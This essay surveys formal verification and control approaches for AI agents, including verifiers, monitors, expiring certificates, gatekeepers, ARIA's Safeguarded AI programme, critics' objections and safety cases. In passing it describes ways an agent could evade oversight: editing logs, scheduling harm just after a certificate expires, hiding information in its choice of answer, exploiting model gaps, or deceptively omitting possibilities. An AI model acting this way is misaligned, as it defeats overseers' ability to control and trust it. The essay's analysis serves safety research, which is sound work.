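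That conversation had no verifier, but one might not have helped. The agent's call was a search for a customer's identity, and the verifier's instructions required it to approve tools of that kind, so the agent would not have needed to find a way around the check.

The audit that counted violations may have been too strict. Sah and colleagues present the refund conversation as a fully safe success by GPT-OSS-20B with the rule-based verifier in the airline domain, but their results give this combination a safe completion rate of zero. Either the count excluded that conversation, or the audit found a violation where the researchers saw none.

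The set-up also lacked a fallback controller. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 conversations, but a control engineer would not build a safety filter that lets a rejected action through after repeated rejections.

Replacing a forbidden action can work better than rejecting it. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which checks each tool call against the rules while the language model is still writing it and steers the model towards a permitted call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. So a check doesn't have to make an agent less useful, at least in closed domains whose rules are already formalized.

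Dantas and colleagues consider the verifier tax the most consequential empirical result in the field, but they give it their lowest certainty grade. The finding comes from one study that nobody has independently replicated, and larger models may recover from a rejection more easily.

### Treating the agent as an opponent

One response is to assume nothing about the controller. The proof must then hold even if the agent uses its tools in the most harmful way the model allows. This takes no extra work for the car with a safety filter, because the filter's proof already covers a network whose commands would drive the car into the obstacle.

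Such a model would let the shop's agent type any name and postcode into the customer search. An analysis would soon show that the agent can open an account without help from the account's owner. Sah and colleagues propose closing this gap with a program that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call in the session. They haven't tested it, and it would need an exception for details that the customer provides.

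The drawback is that the proof can only establish what other software enforces, however good the agent's judgment is. That may be enough for a refund agent with five tools, but an agent with a command line could violate almost any interesting rule, so the proof would fail.

This approach also doesn't help if the model is incomplete, because the imagined opponent can only make moves the model contains. If the model describes a test environment as sealed, the analysis doesn't cover ways out of it.

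### Watching whether the model still fits

Engineers can also check the model while the system runs. Suppose the car's proof assumes that full braking decelerates the car by at least 4 m/s², or 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second. If the speed falls by only 0.1 m/s in that time, the assumption is wrong, and a monitor can detect this at the next reading.

But the car first brakes fully at 51 m. If the road is icy and the car needs 200 m to stop, it will crash even though the monitor correctly raises an alarm. The alarm has to come while there is still a working fallback that doesn't depend on the same false assumption. The car could briefly test its brakes while the road ahead is clear, though this would cause some wear and discomfort.

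For an LLM agent, a monitor could raise an alarm when a tool returns a result that should be impossible under the environment model, or when a program contacts an address that should be unreachable. The drawback is unnecessary alarms, which led Prebet and colleagues to relax a similar check in their highway study.

A lack of alarms doesn't prove that the model of the environment is right. The monitor can check only what its logs record, and a harmful effect outside the modelled environment may not appear in them. An agent that can edit the logs could also remove the evidence.

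Some sceptics like monitoring but say a real guarantee would make it pointless. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI answer that the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate, and that the monitor checks whether it is. This answer is consistent, but it means the real system's safety depends partly on how quickly the monitor detects an error in the model.

### Certificates that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues propose certifying a system for a limited time, which caps how long an unnoticed error can do damage. A system that fails the next verification has to shut down or switch to a safe mode.

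Shorter periods are easier to verify but require more verifications. If each verification takes 20 minutes and covers an hour of operation, an agent that waits for it is idle a quarter of the time. The verifier can avoid the pause by starting 20 minutes early, but then it has to work from a prediction that includes every state the agent might be in at the end of the hour, which makes the next proof harder.

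An hour is also a poor measure for software that can issue thousands of commands in that time, so it may be better to limit the number of actions. And the certificate has to cover the state the agent leaves behind. Otherwise, an agent could schedule a harmful payment for one minute after the certificate expires without violating anything.

Repeated verification doesn't protect against an agent that gradually moves towards a fault in the model. If every verification uses the same faulty model, each can pass, including the last one before the failure.

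### Accepting only the one correct answer

The strictest response is to require a proof that an answer is the only correct one, as the proposal for limiting manipulation does. The AI system then can't choose, from several correct answers, one that exploits a weakness in the model.

Proving that an answer is the only correct one can be much harder than proving that it is correct. A program can check a school timetable for clashes by reading through it, but to prove that no other timetable would work, it has to rule out all the others. Usually other timetables would also work, and the choice among 1,024 equally good ones can carry ten bits of hidden information.

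A tie-breaking rule can make the answer unique, for example by requiring the timetable that comes first alphabetically. But then someone has to prove that every earlier timetable has a clash. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI would also accept the weaker condition of a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

If the specification is wrong, the only answer that satisfies it may still be harmful. The system could also search for a bug in the proof checker, although the checker can be small enough for people to examine closely.

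The refund agent could use this method to calculate a refund if the shop's rules determine the exact amount, but not to answer the customer's email, because many different replies would be acceptable. Sceptics have asked what share of economically valuable work could still be done under this restriction. Most programs, plans and letters would be excluded unless people found a way to reduce each to a single permitted version.

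## Whether control verification is a route to safe advanced AI

A rule that excludes most letters and programs can't govern AI in general. Proponents of such rules have narrower uses in mind, and believe that enough of these, each with a proof, would make advanced AI much less dangerous. Their critics expect proofs to remain limited to machines and some software. Others would keep control engineers' methods for building systems but omit most of the proofs.

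### Control as the first rung

In September 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed "provably safe AI", and in May 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues broadened the idea to guaranteed safe AI. They argue that above some level of risk, AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices already must. They think testing alone can't show this. Verified systems in aviation and rail show that guarantees are possible in important applications.

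Advocates don't plan to prove anything about the advanced AI system itself. They would put it behind a gatekeeper, a verified check that all its outputs have to pass. In a power grid, this might work as follows:

1. The AI system, which has no other connection to the outside, proposes a schedule for the power stations for the next hour. It attaches a proof that no power line will overload.
2. A small program checks the proof against a model of the grid. The model lets demand vary anywhere within a stated range and lets any one power station fail.
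3. If the proof passes, the grid's software carries out the schedule. Otherwise the operator's existing software stays in charge.

As with the safety filter around the car's network, the proof holds even if the AI system is far cleverer than its operators or is looking for a way to cause a blackout. In *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) and the discussion that followed it, Omohundro said that an AI system that can't supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

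The method is meant for systems within a range of capability. The range starts at systems that could copy themselves out of a data centre or help a small group cause a catastrophe. It ends at systems that could discover new physics by computation alone, because these might find effects that the gatekeeper's model leaves out. Within this range, it might be dangerous to converse with a system but safe to use a schedule it produced, once the schedule has been checked. Each application would be narrow, but people could use the same general procedure to build applications in many fields. A proof also helps parties who distrust each other, such as rival governments, because each can run the checker itself.

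All this depends on AI writing most of the models and proofs, since specialists need years to write large ones by hand. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems in about two years. In their hopeful scenario for 2025, groups would adapt an open-weight model to write verified replacements for existing programs, and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Omohundro thought the release of OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, might be the event he had been waiting for.

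Critics say that cars and drones get by without such proofs. Advocates answer that these machines have never faced an opponent that can search for weaknesses as thoroughly as a powerful AI system could. Advocates also want to replace today's untidy software with versions designed for verification.

### Where the critics think it stops

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and he likes formal verification. He declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he examined three ways proofs might make AI safe and found none of them sufficient.

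He rejected proofs about a large model's parameters as hopeless, and most advocates now agree. He argued that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

The last way is to have AI write verified software and tools. He supports this but doesn't think it replaces work on the safety of AI systems, for two reasons. First, ordinary software can't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems for those tasks. Second, a tool easily becomes an agent when somebody asks it for the best next action, has it write the answer as commands for a robot, and runs the process in a loop.

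Even if the proofs worked, competition could discourage companies from requiring them. A grid operator might accept a gatekeeper because blackouts are expensive, but a company that can let an unrestricted agent answer its email has little reason to make the agent wait for a proof. One participant in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* expected a general requirement to be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Governments could impose one anyway, as they did with safety rules for aircraft, but that would require political agreement.

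Hatfield-Dodds also challenged the advocates to write a world model and a specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on altering wild species. An experiment's safety depends on who does it, what they publish and who reads it, so a model of the lab's equipment isn't enough.

Even with software alone, some claims are much harder to prove than others. Proving that a program meets its specification on every input requires little beyond the program's code. To prove that the program breaks nothing else, a prover must account for everything it can reach. Suppose an agent sends another company's database a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. Even if every system behaves exactly as its code dictates, ruling this out would require the code of every such database and a definition of what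 counts as breaking it, which puts the proof out of reach.

The shop's payment software needs a proof of the first kind, while an agent with internet access needs one of the second kind. This is why the critics complain that advocates use closed systems to show that verification is feasible, but open systems to show that it is urgent.

### Ten thousand dollars against a lock

The critics have long asked for a demonstration, and one of them bet money on the outcome. *Provably Safe AI* lists 14 projects that would advance the field, and the eighth is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the shape of the key and check whether it is right, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro suggests separating the two functions, so that nothing within reach of the keyhole reveals the correct pattern.

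Hatfield-Dodds called the project "a beautifully compact crux" and bet that it would fail. Goldhaber took the other side, with $1,000 against $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design, if the proof doesn't cover mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching copies of the lock exist.
- If the locks do exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, with the design in front of them. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
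- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone really produced the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.

At these odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. By April 2025 he put the probability below 10 percent, because he had expected at least one suitable project to start in the previous six months and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how far AI tools alone might get. The first deadline is less than three months away.

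A lock has few parts and no people in it, so it is the kind of system advocates say their method suits. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result would be stronger evidence about money and interest than about what can be proved. It would still count against the expectation that AI would make such projects cheap by 2026. Even for a lock, the specification isn't obvious. One participant asked whether a key-shaped electronic device that adjusts its own cuts and measures the pressure on them would count as a pick.

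### ARIA's plan and what became of it

When critics called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", a product announced but never delivered, Goldhaber replied that the idea was less than a year old. He pointed to ARIA-funded projects that should test the idea.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds speculative research. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original design, which had three parts. First, theorists and programmers would create a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory alone. Second, a non-profit organisation would get £18m to develop the machine learning that would use these tools. Third, other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper to energy networks,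 clinical trials and telecommunications.

The 2024 thesis had a political aim as well. Useful systems with quantitative guarantees were supposed to persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Since then ARIA has changed most of the plan:

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Cancel the £18m machine-learning phase | General AI models would soon have the necessary skills anyway |
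| Early 2026 | Drop the second phase of cyber-physical applications | AI had advanced faster than expected, and cybersecurity was more urgent |
| May 2026 | Publish a new thesis, with the £18m moved to tooling and cybersecurity as the first application | The same pace of progress, and less hope of timely international agreement on gatekeepers |

The first decision was quick. Dalrymple recalled in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than at the start.

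The first-phase application projects are running to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few. It describes in some detail the project of a team called SAILS, which works on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. These are sensible first steps, but ARIA reports no system from this project running with a guarantee.

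For the new cybersecurity work, ARIA wants teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, mostly written by AI. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each finished system. ARIA hasn't yet announced who won the first round of funding.

### No failed proof, but no test either

One of ARIA's reasons is that the pace of progress has refuted its earlier hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the system behind it. If anyone can use an equally capable model through an ordinary chat window, a group planning an attack will use that one. This problem would remain even with a perfect model of the world and a perfect proof, and none of ARIA's other reasons is that a proof failed, so it doesn't support the critics' technical arguments. It does undermine the first position, in which early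 successes with gatekeepers were supposed to lead to a general rule for deploying powerful AI.

Feasibility played some part in the choice of cybersecurity. In the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, cites both the urgent need and the "unusually strong potential" for progress. Dalrymple had mentioned that results come faster in information technology than elsewhere. Critics can say they would have predicted a retreat to closed systems. But people who believed in the method, had 18 months left and expected a wave of AI-assisted attacks might have made the same choice.

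The planned applications would have provided better evidence. If a team had put an AI controller with a quantitative guarantee into an energy network and compared it with existing practice, we would know whether the guarantee was sound and whether the operator still found the system useful. That test won't take place as designed, though Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals, including closed loops with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Ammann also leaves open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, but the programme ends that year, so a demonstration on the scale of the original plan seems unlikely.

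The role of the advanced AI system has changed too. In the original plan it was the controller, and the proof limited what it could do. Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first demonstration is now a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. Here the AI system is the attacker, or in control terms a disturbance. The proof can cover every message that could arrive, so it doesn't need a model of the AI system. This makes the task much easier, and a firewall that holds would be valuable. But it protects only one target, and the AI system remains as dangerous as before to everything else, including the employees who have the passwords.

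### A helicopter as precedent

The firewall has a precedent in HACMS, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA, led it about a decade ago. Its teams put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Hired attackers then tried to break in. According to Ammann, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack. The obstacle was that the effort of proving software correct grew too quickly with its size.

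HACMS supports an important part of the gatekeeper proposal. A gatekeeper is useless if the AI system can take over the computer that runs it, and seL4 is evidence that engineers can build software that resists skilled attackers. But a proof about an operating system covers only the software's behavior, so it doesn't establish how the helicopter will fly. Likewise, a secure gatekeeper can still approve an action that causes a blackout if its model of the grid is wrong.

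Proofs about software also rest on physical assumptions, such as that a memory chip keeps what the program stores in it. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro described an attack called Rowhammer, which accesses rows of memory in a way that flips bits in neighbouring rows. This can make even correct software leak its cryptographic keys. He proposes extending the formal model to cover the chip's electromagnetic behavior, but that makes the model larger and harder to check, and an attacker can still look for an effect one level below what the model covers.

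### Finding proofs and building true models

In 2024 critics predicted that AI would help formal verification too late. Experts had already spent millions of hours on problems such as modelling the human body. The critics argued that AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts, so real help would have to wait for superhuman AI, and by then the danger would have arrived. They did accept that AI was getting better at writing the proofs themselves.

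The advocates' optimism about proving was justified. In about a year, the best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics, had risen from 26 to 63 percent. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) reports that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, later reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what.

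Progress has been slower in software. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, cautions that language models' most impressive proofs are of mathematical theorems, and that the techniques don't carry over directly to proving that a program meets its specification. Willison (2025) reported computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream programming, but in May 2026 Ammann wrote that the ability to verify software hadn't kept pace with AI agents' ability to write it. The scenario in which verified replacements spread in 2025 was too optimistic.

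AI is helpful for proofs even when it is unreliable, because a proof checker can automatically pick out a correct proof from many failed attempts. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1 percent of its attempts. With 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent. The failed attempts use only computing time. Dalrymple adds that a checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover all cases, so AI companies could use it to train better models.

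World models have no such checker. If an AI system writes 500 models of a power grid and five are accurate, Lean can't be used to identify those five. Somebody has to compare the models with the grid. In the braking-car example, an AI system could write the barrier certificate and its proof within seconds, whether the brakes were assumed to deliver 5 m/s² or 4 m/s². Both proofs would be correct, so only testing the car on a track can show which one applies to it.

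AI can speed up modelling, for instance by searching the literature, drafting equations or suggesting which measurement would settle a question. It can also do tedious audits that nobody would pay human experts to do, which the critics' argument about adding more experts overlooks. But some steps can go no faster than information can be collected from the world. The SAILS team had to conduct its interviews before it could model the supply of medicines, presumably because the people who do the work have never written down much of what they know.

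The critics' prediction has held up so far for physical and social systems, but it already looks too pessimistic for software. It could also prove too pessimistic for physical and social systems if AI systems began to produce models of them that stayed accurate over long periods of real-world testing. Producing such models is different from proving theorems, and progress at one isn't a measure of progress at the other.

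Making proofs easier to produce also concentrates the remaining risk in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these, so part of the ARIA programme develops ways for people to examine them. *Asking the Right Question* describes an ideal division of labour, in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a machine checks the long, mechanical part. This works well in mathematics, where the statement of a theorem may fit on one line. It would also work for the refund cap, but for a model of how customers respond to emails, the part a person has to check might run to thousands of pages.

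The AI system that drafts the model may be the same one the model is supposed to restrain. If that system were deceptive, it could leave out a possibility and exploit the omission later. ARIA's approach doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but Ammann acknowledges that the benefit depends on how reliable and aligned they are. She lists as an open question whether the leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

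### Keeping the guard and the fallback

The third position is to forgo a proof for the whole system but still arrange its parts as control engineers do. A separate guard checks actions, a fallback is always ready, and someone writes down the assumptions and monitors whether they still hold. This doesn't require a theorem about the language model. For the refund agent, it means a cap on payments, a queue for doubtful cases, and a list of assumptions such as "no money leaves except through this payment software".

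*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a 2025 essay from inside the formal-methods community, comes close to this view. It distinguishes failures where the computer violates its specification from failures where the computer meets a specification that was wrong about the world. A proof excludes only the first kind, so the essay treats verified software as one layer of defence among several, each with its own weaknesses.

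The essay also dismisses proofs about the large networks themselves. In the most promising attempt, the work needed for a proof about a toy problem grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network ten times as wide would need almost a thousand times as much. That leaves proofs about the ordinary software around the AI system. The essay also suggests an interface that runs a piece of the AI system's code only if it comes with a proof that it meets a specification written by people. At present this is realistic only for code that computes a result and does nothing else, which excludes most of what an agent does, such as sending a message or changing a file.

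The third position can draw on examples from control engineering. The designers of the F-16's Auto GCAS used test flights to choose when it intervenes, and Bloomfield and Rushby's layers of protection for cars don't depend on proving that the perception system is accurate.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can reply that people can trust this arrangement because engineers have verified parts of it. A simplex system tolerates an unreliable main controller because the decision module is correct. If a second language model replaces that module, a determined attacker or a capable agent may find an input that defeats both models. This reply seems right, so supporters of the third position cannot put a number on how safe a very capable agent would be, and they would have to accept that some uses should wait.

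### Safety cases

Guards, tests and proofs can all serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Control engineers have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to write them too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one type of evidence, alongside others such as expert assessment and exercises about possible failures. In its account, the value of a proof depends on how well the verified model matches the system that engineers built.

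This is a much lower standard than the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose, because expert judgement may be used where no formal model exists. It also lets developers address dangers that nobody can yet specify formally, such as scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people who run it. Google DeepMind published a safety justification addressing scheming in 2025.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines whether another company could use Google DeepMind's safety case as part of its own. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played the roles involved at RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker. RobotCorp buys its AI model from a supplier, as a carmaker buys brakes, and has to write a safety case for the finished product, in which Google DeepMind's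 case would cover the model.

RobotCorp faces the same gap as an engineer who has a proof about a neural network but still needs one about the car. A case about the model's tendency to scheme doesn't establish what a robot arm does when the model misjudges where a person is standing. If the supplier's case leaves such a concern unresolved, RobotCorp can add safeguards, such as a separate controller that limits the arm's speed and force near people. Proving properties of that controller is feasible because the arm has only a few joints and well-known equations of motion.
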